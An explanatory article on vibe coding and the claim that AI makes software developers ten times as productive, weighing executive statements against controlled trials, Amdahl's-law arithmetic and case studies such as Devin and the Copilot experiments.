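# Vibe coding, the tenfold productivity claim and the gains that have been measured

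## What vibe coding is and how a productivity gain is measured

Vibe coding is making software by telling an AI system in plain language what to build and running the result to see whether it works, without reading the code. The AI system is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, including computer code. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla, coined the name in a post on X on 2 February 2025. Programmers were already using LLMs by then, a practice broadly called AI-assisted programming. It ranges from accepting a suggested line of code to handing over a whole project, and vibe coding is one form of it.

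The name "vibe coding" came with a promise that AI would make a developer, or a whole team, ten times as productive. Measured results vary widely. In one experiment, programmers with an AI tool finished a task in 55.8 percent less time, and in another, experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI than without it. In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence and argued that such findings mostly stop conflicting after accounting for what each researcher measured, how broadly and over how long a period. These differences may not explain all of the disagreement, but they are the right place to start, because people use "productivity" to mean at least five different things.

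### Karpathy's post and Willison's boundary

Karpathy described a weekend habit. He spoke his requests aloud to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI model, and hardly touched the keyboard. He accepted every change Cursor proposed and wrote, "I don't read the diffs anymore" (a diff shows which lines of a file have changed). He pasted error messages back without comment, and when the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. In the post, which the developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced in full on his weblog, Karpathy said he thought the method was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

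Within seven weeks people were using the term for any code written with AI help. Willison (2025) objected to this in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, defining vibe coding as "building software with an LLM without reviewing the code it writes". If a developer reviews the code, tests it thoroughly and can explain it to somebody else, he considered that ordinary software development, even if a model wrote the code. He had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments himself and recommended the practice where a bug would do little harm. Karpathy replied a few days later, in a comment that Willison (2025) also posted, that he rarely went "full out vibe coding" and more often still looked at the code.

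In general use, the term also covers AI-assisted programming in which someone reviews the code. Collins Dictionary chose vibe coding as its Word of the Year for 2025 and defined it as using AI "to assist with the writing of computer code", which would include a professional who reads every line (Kolirin, 2025, *‘Vibe coding’ named Collins Dictionary’s Word of the Year*). Willison complained about two forthcoming books with the term in their titles, one of which offered to teach readers to build "production-grade" software (2025, *Two publishers and three authors fail to understand what “vibe coding” means*). By February 2026, the software engineer Addy Osmani was calling it a "suitcase term" that people applied to both weekend hacks and disciplined engineering (2026, *Agentic Engineering*).

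Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources in *Vibe Coding in Software Development* and defined vibe coding at two levels. At the minimum, a developer describes what they want mainly in natural language, and an LLM writes and revises the code. The stricter definition, which follows Karpathy, adds that the developer does little or no line-by-line review and accepts or rejects the code mainly on how it behaves.

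The line between vibe coding and other AI-assisted programming is blurred in practice. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, studied about eight and a half hours of video in which programmers who said they were vibe coding talked through their work. These programmers scanned the generated code, opened error consoles and edited by hand when the model got stuck, so by Willison's test much of what they did was not vibe coding. Willison himself (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, admitted that he no longer reviews every line his AI tools write, even for production work. He treats the tools like another team in a large company, whose code he would read only if something broke. This makes him uneasy, because each time unchecked code works, he becomes more likely to trust the tools at the wrong moment.

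The strict sense is the one that matters for judging a productivity claim, because a developer who skips reading the code saves time now but risks problems later. Most of the measured figures don't involve that tradeoff. Michels and colleagues point out that productivity studies have most directly measured developers who review and test what the model produces. Figures from such studies apply to AI-assisted programming and may be too low or too high for vibe coding.

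### One session, step by step

Karpathy's *Vibe coding MenuGen* is a detailed account of how he vibe-coded a web app that turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of each dish. He had little experience of web development and wrote none of the code.

He began by describing the app to Cursor, which was running Anthropic's model Claude 3.7. The model quickly wrote the pages a user would see. He ran the app on his own computer, liked it and felt 80 percent done, though he later put the true figure nearer 20. Then he had to connect it to outside services that would read the menu and draw the pictures. The model kept writing requests in formats those services no longer accepted, so the requests failed. He copied the services' documentation into the chat and the model tried again. The code for taking payments produced more errors, and he told the model to "fix errors" a few times until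 it had patched them.

A vibe coder in the strict sense gives the model an instruction, runs the generated code without reviewing it, pastes back any error and runs the code again. Sarkar and Drosos divided the cycle they saw on video into eight steps, and in their version the programmer reviews the generated code and accepts or rejects it before testing the application.

MenuGen also shows why reviewing the model's code matters. Customers bought credits through the payment company Stripe, and the model had written code that matched each payment to a user by email address. A customer might well give Stripe one address and sign in to the app with another, and would then pay and receive nothing. A trial purchase with the same address in both places would have worked, so running the app was a poor way to find the flaw. Karpathy caught it because he happened to be watching the model's work closely,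 and he had the model match payments by a unique user number instead.

Small misunderstandings can also persist. In another video that Sarkar and Drosos describe, a user building a currency app asked for historical exchange rates, meaning rates over a range of dates. The model supplied a picker for a single date, and the user accepted it as good enough. Later the user explicitly asked for a range in a different part of the app, but the new code still fetched rates for one date.

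It is hard to say how often vibe coding sessions go well. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) sorted 132 descriptions of them from blogs and other informal sources. Of these, 64 percent were of instant success, 13 percent of a struggle with repeated prompts, and 11 percent of breakdown or abandonment. The sample includes only experiences people chose to write about, and people have more reason to post when their app works right away.

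*FlowCheck* (2026) was a more controlled test and gave less favourable results. Researchers had three AI systems each build four small web apps from a fixed script of prompts, which asked for a first version, an added feature, a reorganisation of the code and a changed feature. They compared the results by hand with expectations they had written beforehand and found 23 failures, about two per app, with every system affected. Because the fixed script didn't ask for repairs, the count is closer to the number of failures a vibe coder would have to notice than to the number that would remain at the end. The systems tested were also not the best available, since Anthropic had already released stronger models than the Claude Opus 4.7 used in the test.

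### The tools, and the path from code to release

The evidence covers four kinds of tool. Autocomplete tools suggest the next lines while the developer types. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first that developers widely adopted. Interactive agents, such as Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, respond to a written request by editing several files, running commands and correcting their own mistakes while the developer watches and approves. Autonomous agents work on a task alone until they submit a result. Browser-based app builders, such as Lovable and Replit, write a complete web application from a description and run it on the same page. Their intended users may not know how to program.

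The categories overlap. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) notes that a developer can use Claude Code interactively on a small job and then leave it alone with a larger one. The tool doesn't always determine whether somebody is vibe coding, either. Ignoring the code is hard with autocomplete, where suggestions appear under the cursor, and easy with an app builder, but with the tools in between it is up to the person. Michels and colleagues cite a professional developer, Peter Steinberger, who described running about a hundred agents at once on one project without reading what they wrote.

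In a team, code passes through several stages before it reaches users. Developers keep the code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. They save their work there as commits, each a bundle of related changes with a short description, and can undo a commit later. When a piece of work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the shared code. Colleagues review it, sometimes ask for corrections, and merge it. From time to time the team packages the merged code as a release, a numbered version that users can install.

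Tools differ in how much of this path they cover. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines. An interactive agent can also help with commits and pull requests, while an autonomous agent opens the pull request itself. In Demirer and colleagues' account, none of them takes over the release. A lone vibe coder can skip nearly all of the path by accepting everything and putting the app online, which is part of the appeal. Demirer and colleagues excluded Lovable and Replit from their data because those products mainly serve people who are not developers, so their study of more than 100,000 GitHub users covers little of that kind of work.

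### Five things called productivity, and the evidence for them

A developer who says AI has made her ten times as productive might mean that a task which used to take ten hours now takes one. The speed gain is the ratio between the two times. She might instead mean that she produces ten times as many lines of code, commits or pull requests. Willison asks what else breaks when a developer goes from 200 lines a day to 2,000. That tenfold rise in volume is not, on its own, evidence of a tenfold rise in anything a customer would notice. Michels and colleagues list the confusion of volume with productivity among the main reasons why published figures disagree.

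A company may instead announce its AI-written share, the fraction of new code that an AI system generated. This share doesn't measure productivity, because it can be the same whether or not output has grown. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a week. If it still produces 1,000 lines and AI writes 900 of them, the share is 90 percent and output is unchanged. The share is also 90 percent if the developers keep writing 1,000 lines and AI adds 9,000, which gives the team ten times as much code.

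Software delivered is a stricter measure because it counts only the releases or working features that pass review and reach users. A further measure is value, which is what the work is worth to the people who pay for it or use it. The value gain is the worth of a person's total work with AI divided by its worth without AI, and it can be far smaller than the speed gain.

A developer with a 40-hour week might spend four hours with an AI agent on an internal dashboard that would have taken her 40 hours by hand, a tenfold speed gain. The dashboard is worth only about as much to her employer as five hours of her usual work, so she would never have spent a whole week on it. She spends the other 36 hours as before. Her week is now worth about 41 hours of ordinary work instead of 40, a value gain of 1.025, so little has changed overall even though she built the dashboard ten times as fast.

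Evidence about these quantities comes in four kinds. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, so any systematic difference in the results comes from the AI. In a comparison of adopters with non-adopters, researchers follow people or firms that chose to use a tool and similar ones that did not, but those who chose it may have been about to speed up anyway. Telemetry is activity data that development tools record automatically. It is good for counting commits but poor for judging whether they were useful. In a survey, developers estimate their own gains.

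The categories overlap because many comparisons of adopters rely on telemetry. Careful studies also report a confidence interval, usually at the 95 percent level, to show the range of effect sizes compatible with the data.

Much of what people write about vibe coding isn't based on any such measurement. Siddeeq and colleagues found 159 sources with usable information on outcomes. Of these, 109 reported on productivity, but 22 of the 109 only made assertions about it. They rated the evidence on short-term productivity as weak. Most of the comparable studies reported a gain, but some reported a loss.

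### From percentages to multiples

Trials usually report a change in the time a task takes, while promised gains are given as multiples of speed. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the multiple. If a task takes 55.8 percent less time, it takes 44.2 percent of the old time, and 1 / 0.442 is a 2.26-fold speed gain. If it takes 19 percent longer, the result is 1 / 1.19, or 0.84-fold, which is a slowdown. A tenfold gain means 90 percent less time.

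The productivity gain does not rise evenly with the percentage of time saved. Taking 55.8 percent less time is a 2.26-fold gain, though a reader who hears "55.8 percent faster" may take this to mean 1.56-fold. Going from 50 to 55.8 percent less time raises the gain only from 2-fold to 2.26-fold, whereas going from 80 to 90 percent less raises it from 5-fold to 10-fold.

All of that concerns one task. For a whole project, let the total time without AI be 1, let *p* be the fraction of it that AI speeds up, and let *s* be the speed gain on that fraction. The untouched part still takes 1 − *p*. The rest now takes *p*/*s*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall gain:

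1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in the 1960s about computers with many processors. As *s* grows without limit, *p*/*s* approaches zero and the overall gain approaches a maximum of 1 / (1 − *p*), where 1 − *p* is the share of the work that isn't sped up.

How high the ceiling is depends on how much of the work is coding. According to the consulting firm Bain's *Technology Report* (2025), writing and testing code take about 25 to 35 percent of the time from the first idea to the launch of a product. The figure comes from surveys of large software companies, and it describes the calendar of a product, which is different from the working day of a developer. With coding at 30 percent, the formula gives these results:

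| Change in coding time | Speed gain on coding | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 19 percent longer | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 50 percent less | 2 | 1.18 |
| 55.8 percent less | 2.26 | 1.20 |
| 80 percent less | 5 | 1.32 |
| 90 percent less | 10 | 1.37 |
| no time at all | unlimited | 1.43 |

So even if coding took no time, the product would come out only 1.43 times as fast. The limit is 1.33 times at the low end of Bain's range and 1.54 times at the high end. To reach tenfold overall, AI has to speed up at least 90 percent of the work. At exactly 90 percent, that work would have to take no time, and at 95 percent it would have to go 19 times as fast. A tenfold claim about a company's whole output is therefore also a claim about design, planning, review, testing and launch.

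The same formula can be used to estimate the coding speedup from the overall gain. Bain reported that teams with AI assistants were 10 to 15 percent more productive. If coding is 30 percent of the work, a team would get that overall gain by coding 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast, which is less than a 2.26-fold gain but closer to it than 10 to 15 percent is. Bain did not specify what it counted as productivity, so this is only a rough check.

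Amdahl's law assumes that the remaining work stays the same, but it may change. AI can help draft requirements or review pull requests, which raises *p* and the maximum overall gain. The extra code can also lengthen the review queue, making the overall gain smaller than the formula predicts. Demirer and colleagues build a fuller version, a "weak-link" model in which plentiful code cannot make up for scarce human attention. A later Bain report, quoted in iStart's *AI coding runs into real-world limits*, extends the concern beyond engineering, arguing that producing code five times as fast does little for a company if its sales and operations don't speed up.

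*p* also varies with the kind of project, so vibe coding can speed up some projects more than Bain's figure suggests. A throwaway app for one user needs no release plan or reviewers, so nearly all the work is coding, *p* is close to 1, and a tenfold gain is quite possible. Karpathy's first version of MenuGen was close to this kind of project. When he turned it into a product that strangers could pay for, he spent most of his time in the browser, registering accounts, copying keys and changing settings that the model could not reach.

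## The tenfold claim: who made it and what it rested on

A tenfold gain on a throwaway app is easy to believe, but companies and investors heard a larger promise, that AI would multiply the output of professional teams. The number in that promise came from the "10x engineer", a term programmers have used for decades for someone who supposedly gets ten times as much done as a colleague in the same job. The term compares people with one another, although its best-known evidence comes from a 1960s experiment designed to test a tool.

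### From 10x engineers to 10x tools

In 1968, computing departments were arguing over whether programmers should work online, at a terminal connected to the computer, or offline, handing in a program and waiting for the results. Sackman, Erikson and Grant compared the two that year in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*. Twelve experienced programmers each wrote one program that evaluated algebraic equations and another that found the only path through a maze. Each debugged one program online and the other offline, where the results of every run took two hours to come back. Debugging was 50 to 300 percent faster online by the researchers' estimate, but the difference was statistically significant by the usual standard only after they adjusted for each person's coding skill.

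The differences between programmers were much larger than the effect of the tool being tested. One programmer took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and another took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. For the maze program the ratio was 26 to 1. On most of their measures, Sackman and colleagues wrote, individuals differed "typically by an order of magnitude", meaning about tenfold.

The 28 to 1 ratio was itself an exaggeration. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, went back to the raw data and found that the ratio mixed people who had debugged online with people who had debugged offline. Within either group the widest gap was 14 to 1. Three of the twelve had also written in assembly language, which is slow to work in, and without them the gap fell to 9.5 to 1. Prechelt objected to comparing the best person with the worst at all, because a larger group is likely to include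 someone slower still. In his data on 614 people and 61 tasks, the typical person in the slower half took about twice as long as the typical person in the faster half.

Tenfold also became a standard for judging tools. In 1986 the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that no single development in technology or management would by itself improve software productivity tenfold within a decade. The AI claim is also about improvement, since it compares a developer using AI with the same developer working without it. Differences between good and bad programmers, however large, don't show how much a tool can improve any one programmer's productivity.

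People still run the two ideas together. CoderLegion's *AI Coding Tools Are Making Engineers 10x Faster. Here's the Catch* begins with the old 10x engineer and moves on to Todd Fisher, chief executive of CTM. Fisher starts from the assumption that AI makes one firm's engineer ten times as productive, and reasons that it is probably doing the same for a competitor's.

### Y Combinator's small teams

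In March 2025 Jared Friedman, a managing partner at the startup investor Y Combinator, said that AI had generated 95 percent of the code at a quarter of the companies in its winter 2025 batch. He said the founders were "highly technical" and would have built their products from scratch a year earlier, according to Slashdot's *A Quarter of Startups in YC's Current Cohort*. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, gave the same figure as a share of lines of code and called people who doubted vibe coding "coping", according to TBPN Digest's *Garry Tan* (2025).

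Tan's more ambitious claim was about staffing. He told CNBC, in an interview quoted in LeadDev's *95% AI-written code?* (2025), that founders no longer need "a team of 50 or 100 engineers" and so don't have to raise as much money. If five engineers now do what fifty did, that is a tenfold gain in software delivered per engineer.

In the CNBC report that Newsio (2025) republished, Tan's evidence was that the batch as a whole had grown by 10 percent a week for nine months, which he credited to advances in AI. That compounds to roughly a 41-fold increase, which is extraordinary even for very small companies. It is hard to know how much of this growth came from faster programming, because Tan has also offered another explanation. In Mixergy's *Garry Tan*, he said startups' weekly revenue growth had risen from 2–4 percent to 10–20 percent because customers who used to feel vaguely that they ought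 to replace their software now want the new product as soon as they see a demonstration. Demand like that can make a company grow much faster even if its engineers work at the old pace.

These were also new companies with little existing code to maintain. According to Slashdot, Tan himself warned that AI-generated code might have problems at scale and that developers would still need traditional coding skills to keep a product going.

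### Amodei's 90 percent

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. According to the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said programmers would still specify the app, make the main design decisions, fit the new code to existing code and judge whether the design was secure. He expected AI to make people more productive while they still had to do those tasks, but thought it would eventually take over the tasks too.

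Cutting coding work by 90 percent makes coding ten times as fast, so it is easy to hear "90 percent" as "tenfold". But the whole project speeds up tenfold only if coding is all of the work. If coding is 30 percent of the project, the project goes only 1.37 times as fast.

The forecast also missed its date. In October 2025, seven months on, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research checked it against Amodei's later statements and conversations with Anthropic employees in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic merged. The figure was probably nearer 90 percent counting everything useful, including scripts run once and thrown away.

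By January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, had written that AI generated all of his own code and "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic. Amodei's looser forecast, that AI might write essentially all code within a year, was therefore about right for Anthropic, which makes the tool and has a strong incentive to use it. The forecast did not hold at Google, where AI's share was 75 percent in April 2026, thirteen months after he spoke.

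Cherny also reported 22 pull requests on one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. Those counts are unusually high, but they don't measure how large or valuable the changes were.

Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as fast if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code, which raises the AI-written share but adds little useful output. A reader commenting on the post argued that good companies hold developers responsible for what they merge, so the extra code should be worth having, and said they would be surprised by a speedup below fourfold. The two disagree about the value of the extra code, which the AI-written share doesn't measure.

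### Google: three-quarters of the code and a 10 percent gain

Google has published the longest series of these shares. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, according to Fortune (2024). In Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), Pichai reported that the share was 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent by April 2026, with engineers approving the AI's code.

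In June 2025, when the share of Google's code written by AI was somewhere between a quarter and a half, Pichai put the increase in "engineering velocity" across the company at 10 percent. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he calls this increase the most important metric and distinguishes it from the percentage of code AI had written. He said Google tried to measure it rigorously, but he did not describe the calculation. Fridman replied that he felt about five times as productive in his own programming, which he does on the side. Pichai thought 10 percent was "a massive number" for an organisation with tens of thousands of engineers. Google also planned to hire more engineers the following year, whereas Tan described startups that can do without them.

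Pichai's 10 percent is the most useful figure any of these executives has given, because it covers the whole company and is an attempt to measure speed. He also had little to gain from a low number, since Google sells AI models to programmers. The figure is close to what Bain found for teams with AI assistants.

It is also old. Pichai told Fridman that the next big gain would come when agents became more robust, and in 2026 he began to report gains from agents. In April he said that agents and engineers together had finished a complicated code migration, which moves existing software to a new language or system, six times faster than engineers alone could have a year before. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) said such time comparisons are nearly impossible to check.

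Pichai (2026) raised the multiple in July, saying in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that a team working on the Chrome browser was "on track to accelerate delivery by eight times", fitting a two-year schedule into three months. This is one of the strongest claims a large company has made in the second half of 2026, and it is fairly close to tenfold. It was a projection for unfinished work and used a planned schedule as the baseline, so any slack in the plan would make the gain look larger.

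The kind of work matters too. The Chrome team was refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does. Refactoring and migration suit AI unusually well because they involve many similar edits and the old program shows how the new one should behave. Engineers also spend little time deciding what to build. If such work took up a fifth of a company's engineering time and AI made it eight times as fast, the company's engineering as a whole would be 1.21 times as fast.

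One pattern Michels and colleagues found across the research on AI coding is that gains shrink when measured more broadly. Google's narrow figure of eightfold and its broad figure of 10 percent are a year apart, so progress may explain some of the gap. Pichai gave no new company-wide estimate alongside the multiples.

None of these speakers presented a measured tenfold gain for a team. Their claims compare as follows.

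| Claim | Quantity | Method disclosed | Speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Tan, March 2025: 95 percent of code at a quarter of startups | AI-written share | Share of lines | Y Combinator owns part of each startup |
| Tan, March 2025: no need for 50 or 100 engineers | Software delivered, by implication | Inference from the batch's growth | The same |
| Amodei, March 2025: 90 percent within six months | AI-written share | Personal forecast | Anthropic sells coding models |
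| Pichai, June 2025: 10 percent more velocity | Speed gain across the company | Internal estimate | Google sells coding models |
| Cherny, January 2026: all of his code, 49 pull requests in two days | AI-written share and volume | His own count | He works on Claude Code |
| Pichai, April 2026: 75 percent of new code | AI-written share | None | Google sells coding models |
| Pichai, April 2026: migration six times faster | Speed gain on one project | Comparison with engineers alone a year earlier | The same |
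| Pichai, July 2026: Chrome work eight times faster | Speed gain on one project | Projection against a two-year schedule | He was addressing investors |

### Devin, the AI software engineer

Some vendors promised more than faster developers. In March 2024 the company Cognition introduced Devin as a fully autonomous software engineer, which customers could message like a colleague and leave to work alone. Contrary Research, which writes reports on private companies for investors, explained the reasoning behind such products. Assistants that only suggest code tend to move the delay into testing, integration and review, so a system that takes responsibility for the whole task should bring a larger gain.

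Cognition's headline figure was that Devin resolved 13.86 percent of the issues in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from GitHub projects. That was about three times the previous best, but Devin still failed on about six issues out of seven. A benchmark pass rate does not measure any of the five quantities that people call productivity.

Early customers got results in line with the benchmark. An engineer at the AI company Liquid AI tried Devin on ten tasks in December 2024 and described the results in *Testing Devin* (2024). Devin fully completed one task, the simplest, and partly completed another, at a total cost of $212. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, tried it on 20 tasks at the AI company Answer.AI and counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results.

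In their list of tasks, all three of Devin's successes came from new projects and research, such as moving data from one online service to another, and none of the nine tasks that involved analysing or changing existing code succeeded. Failed attempts could also take longer than working without the tool. One of the team spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a single feature, gave up and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes. Another asked for a deployment that the hosting service does not support, and Devin spent more than a day on it, inventing features that did not exist. The team couldn't predict which tasks would work, so they couldn't give Devin only the ones it could do.

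This is a case study of one product at the end of 2024, based on 20 tasks that the testers picked themselves. Agents have improved greatly since. Engineers at Liquid AI could merge one of Devin's ten attempts unchanged, but a year later Cherny was merging more than twenty agent-written pull requests a day. In April 2026, Pichai described Google's engineers as directing groups of autonomous agents.

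Peter Steinberger, the developer who ran about a hundred of OpenAI's Codex agents on one project without reading their code, has the most extreme working method in Michels and colleagues' review. He does not stop to follow individual tasks or wait for them, and he queues new ones faster than the agents can finish. He posted about the method in December 2025. In February 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, so he now has a stake in the method too.

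### Voege's objection and the reply to it

In the summer of 2025, the software engineer Colton Voege read posts by people who said AI had made them 10 to 100 times as productive, and he began to worry that he was falling behind. *No, AI is not Making Engineers 10x as Productive* describes how he tried Claude Code, Cursor and other agents to find out what he had missed. He found them good at routine JavaScript but poor at following the conventions of a large codebase.

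Voege's main argument would stand even with better tools. He takes ten times the productivity to mean ten times the outcomes, so a team would have to ship in a week and a half what used to take a quarter. All the other work in that quarter, from deciding what to build to waiting for deployments, would also have to go ten times as fast. He discusses code review at length, describing a developer who asks a colleague to look at a change, turns to something else, gets comments some hours later, answers them and waits again. If everybody produces ten times as much code, reviewers have ten times as much to read. Product managers can't interview ten users at once either.

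This is Amdahl's law with a detailed description of the work that AI doesn't speed up. Voege also explains why sensible people might still believe in the tenfold gain. He has had bursts of it himself. AI once wrote him a custom rule for ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript for mistakes, in a few minutes instead of several hours. But he needs only about one such rule a year. If he had to write them constantly, he would learn how ESLint works, and the advantage would mostly disappear. The speed also depended on his not caring whether the code was readable. A developer who generalises from a task like that will badly overestimate the gain.

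He also noticed that the people making the largest claims were usually founders, managers or investors talking about somebody else's productivity. This is true of Tan, Amodei and Pichai, but Cherny and Steinberger describe their own work. Voege had known engineers who were ten times as valuable as others, mainly because they prevented unnecessary work, for instance by talking a manager out of a feature that was never feasible. In his experience AI encourages unnecessary work, because it makes overbuilding so easy.

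Even people who like the tools accepted much of this. Willison (2025), in a comment on Voege's post, estimated that AI made him two to five times as productive at typing code into a computer, which he called a small portion of his job. If coding is 30 percent of the work, that speedup would make an engineer 1.18 to 1.32 times as productive overall. Willison thought Voege's estimate, that AI speeds up certain tasks by 20 to 50 percent with a smaller effect overall, was too low for engineers who know the tools well. He still considered a tenfold gain unrealistic in most cases.

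Voege's weak point is assuming that the work around the code stays the same. Advocates of agents reply that the gain comes from reorganising that work. A developer who supervises one agent still has to wait for it, which limits the time she saves. If she has twenty agents working at once, it hardly matters that each needs an hour, and she is limited by the number of tasks she can describe and check. She can then cut the checking by having other agents review the code or, like Steinberger, by not reading it. In terms of Amdahl's law, the advocates are increasing the fraction of the work that AI speeds up.

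The argument is sound as arithmetic, and Steinberger's method shows that at least one skilled developer can work this way. But the method means giving up human review, which brings back the risks of vibe coding in the strict sense. It can also be expensive. In May 2026 three developers on the open-source project OpenClaw were running about a hundred agents to review every pull request, issue and commit, and Michels and colleagues report that their thirty-day OpenAI bill was $1,305,088.81. That is about $435,000 per developer, so the extra software would need to be worth a great deal to count as a value gain. The developers defended the cost as deliberate.

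A large company is less free to reorganise in this way than three people on an open-source project. AI generates 75 percent of new code at Google, but engineers still approve it, so a change can wait for a reviewer, much as Voege described.

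## The Copilot experiments: 55.8 percent on one task, 26 percent in three companies

Before the tenfold claim, vendors of AI coding tools most often quoted a gain of 55 percent. That figure came from an experiment on GitHub Copilot in the spring of 2022, when Copilot only suggested code as the developer typed. Over the next two years, researchers tested similar tools on harder tasks and in ordinary work, and mostly found smaller gains. Agents have since replaced autocomplete, so these results don't show what AI coding tools can do in late 2026. But a lot of marketing still relies on them, and they show how much the gain depends on the task.

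### A web server in 71 minutes

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and asked each to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. They chose 45 at random to use Copilot, after a one-minute introductory video. The other 50 worked without it but could search the web. Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8 percent less than the 161 minutes that the others averaged.

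With only 70 finishers, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 21 to 89 percent less time, which means working 1.27 to nine times as fast. Copilot very probably helped on this task, but the experiment gives only an imprecise estimate of how much. All four people who took more than 300 minutes were in the group without Copilot, but the result held when the researchers left them out.

The task suited the tool unusually well. The simple server only had to turn the text of a request into the text of a response, without handling network traffic, and the instructions listed the cases it had to cover. Participants started from a template, so nobody had to understand a large existing program. The instructions were in a comment in the file that participants edited. Copilot bases its suggestions on the code and comments around the cursor, so it probably received most of the specification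 as input. Its model was trained on public code on GitHub, where simple web servers are common.

The researchers also supplied twelve automatic tests, which participants could read but not change. Timing stopped when a participant's code first passed all twelve. Participants could accept a suggestion, run the tests and see at once whether it was good enough. Vibe coders work the same way, except that here the tests covered everything that counted toward finishing the task. No colleague reviewed the code and nobody had to maintain it. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so participants had little reason to polish code that already passed.

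The researchers had an interest in the result, since Peng worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and two of his three co-authors worked at GitHub. But in the paper they acknowledge that the gain may differ on other tasks, that the experiment did not involve large collaborative projects, and that they did not examine code quality.

Participants also estimated the gain, and both groups guessed 35 percent on average, well below the measured figure. The group without Copilot had seen only a one-minute demonstration before guessing, so the matching estimates may reflect what people expected more than what they noticed.

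### Harder tasks at Google and McKinsey

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) at Google started from the same web server task but wanted something closer to their engineers' daily work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, they gave 96 of the company's engineers an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines, and asked them to turn it into a service that records messages from a fake product. The engineers had to read unfamiliar code, find their way around Google's internal systems, and update the tests and build files. Half of them, chosen at random, used three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new place, and a box for requesting edits in plain language.

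Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without it took 114, a 16 percent saving. The researchers' best estimate was 21 percent, from a regression on the logarithm of time, which compares ratios instead of minutes. The regression adjusted for seniority, daily coding hours and previous use of AI. The simple comparison was statistically significant, but the adjusted estimate was not, and its confidence interval runs from about 40 percent less time to 3 percent more.

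Paradis and colleagues thought the gap with the Copilot experiment probably came mainly from the participants, since full-time Google engineers are a less varied group than freelancers on Upwork. The task could explain it just as well, because the researchers had deliberately made it harder, and the tools were different too. The trial can't separate these causes. Google was also testing its own tools, though it reported a much smaller gain than the Copilot experiment did.

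The consulting firm McKinsey compared different kinds of work directly. Deniz, Gnanasambandam and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing developer productivity with generative AI*, had more than 40 of the firm's developers do common programming tasks over several weeks. Each developer used AI on half of the tasks and worked without it on the other half. They had two tools, one that answered questions in a chat and one that suggested code in the editor. The savings varied a lot by task:

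- writing documentation: 45 to 50 percent less time
- writing new code: 35 to 45 percent
- refactoring existing code: 20 to 30 percent
- tasks the developers rated as highly complex: less than 10 percent

The claim in the article's subtitle that developers can finish coding tasks "up to twice as fast" fits only the top of the range for documentation. Developers recorded their own start, end and break times, and McKinsey published no confidence intervals, so the ranking of task types is more reliable than the exact percentages. The ranking makes sense because autocomplete saves typing and looking things up, which is most of the work in documenting a function but little of it in a complex task. Developers using the tools were still 25 to 30 percent more likely to finish complex tasks in the time allowed.

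### Three companies, and the people who ignored the email

All three of those studies timed people on set tasks. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) measured ordinary work instead, using trials of Copilot with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the trials to decide whether to adopt the tool, and the researchers, two of whom worked at Microsoft, analysed the data and later published the study in *Management Science*. They found that developers who used Copilot completed 26.1 percent more tasks a week, counting each pull request as a task.

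Each company randomly assigned who could use Copilot and when. In September 2022 Microsoft emailed an invitation to about half of its 1,746 participants, randomizing some individually and others by team. In July 2023 Accenture picked 61 percent of 320 developers in Southeast Asia, trained them and asked their managers to encourage them to use Copilot. The manufacturer invited all of its 3,054 developers in random order over about six weeks that autumn, so early teams could be compared with teams still waiting.

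The invitations were randomised, but developers chose whether to accept them. Only 8.5 percent of the invited Microsoft developers signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5 percent, and in April Microsoft opened Copilot to everyone, earlier than planned, because people in the control group were asking for it. The two groups' use of Copilot therefore differed a lot for only a couple of months.

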